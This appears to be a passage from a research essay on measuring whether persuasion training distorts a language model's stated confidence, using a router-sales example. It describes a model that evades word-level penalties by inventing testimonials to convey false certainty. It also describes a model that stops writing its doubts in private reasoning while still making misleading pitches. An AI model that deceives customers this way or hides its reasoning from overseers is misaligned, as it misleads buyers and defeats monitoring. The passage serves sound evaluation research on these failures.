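The run didn't involve persuasion or stated confidence, but similar pressure could arise in the router shop. If the shop penalised the words "will" and "guaranteed", the model could convey the same certainty through tone or an invented testimonial. A better check is to show readers the pitch, ask them how likely the router is to work, and compare their answers with 60%. The shop should also avoid penalising doubts in the model's private reasoning. A note that "this probably won't help" is useful evidence that the model knows the pitch is misleading, and a model penalised for such notes may stop writing them but keep making the same pitch.

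### Testing a persuasion-trained model

To find out whether persuasion training has changed a model's self-assessment, researchers need to compare the model with a copy saved before training and another trained for just as long with a reward unrelated to persuasion, such as one for clear writing. Without the second copy, they can't separate the effect of persuasion training from that of reinforcement learning in general. Repeating each training run a few times would show how much the results vary by chance.

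The test should start with factual questions that the models didn't see in training. Some should be about the products the models sell, some about rival products, and some about unrelated subjects. The product questions should include true and false claims, as well as claims that help a sale and claims that hurt it. Researchers should ask the models to state their confidence as a percentage, in a format that didn't appear in training.

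Researchers should report stated probability minus actual rate separately for claims that help sales and claims that hurt them, because pooling the answers could hide the effect. Suppose 60% of the claims in each group are true, and the model's average estimate for each group is 60% before training. If its average after training is 75% for claims that help sales and 45% for claims that hurt them, its overall average is still 60%. Researchers should also report the Brier score and AUROC, and ask the model about the opposite of each claim. If it gives 80% to "the router will fix this fault" and 50% to "the router will not fix this fault", it has become too ready to agree with any claim it is given.

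A similar check works even when the correct answers are unknown. Damani and colleagues sampled several of a model's answers to the same question, averaged its confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. Researchers could apply this to questions about the future, such as which of four products will sell best next year.

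To test a model's forecasts of its own success, researchers should ask it to estimate its chance of a sale before each conversation, then compare the average forecast with the actual sales rate of the same version of the model. When the success rate is near 50%, chance alone can shift the measured rate by about three percentage points either way in 1,000 conversations, and by about ten in 100. Researchers can also run contests between identical copies of the model, where calibrated forecasts would average 50%, as in the debates.

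Researchers should then ask the model the same questions in different situations: in a new conversation with no role, after an instruction to sell but before the pitch, and halfway through the pitch. They could also show it the finished pitch in another new conversation, without saying who wrote it. Each time, the model should report both its belief in the claim and its commitment to it. Researchers could also borrow the swap that Yaldiz and colleagues used, and insert a pitch for a rival product before asking about the router. If the estimate follows whichever pitch came last, the model is basing its confidence on the text in its context.

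| Change relative to the copy trained without persuasion | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The pitch sounds surer, but the estimates are the same everywhere | Only the sales talk has changed |
| Estimates are higher during the pitch but not in a new conversation | The role or the preceding text raises them |
| In a new conversation, estimates are higher for claims that help sales and lower for claims that hurt them | Reported beliefs have moved towards the pitch |
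| Estimates are higher for every claim, including unrelated ones | The model has learned to state high numbers or to agree |
| Forecast sales exceed actual sales by more than before, but factual estimates are the same | The model has come to overrate its persuasiveness |

If estimates have changed in a new conversation, truth probes fitted separately to each copy can help show whether the change extends to the model's activations. Researchers could also offer the model contracts that pay for each success and charge for each failure, as in Barkan and colleagues' coding test. A model that states 90% confidence but turns down contracts that would be profitable at a 70% success rate probably isn't acting on its stated confidence.
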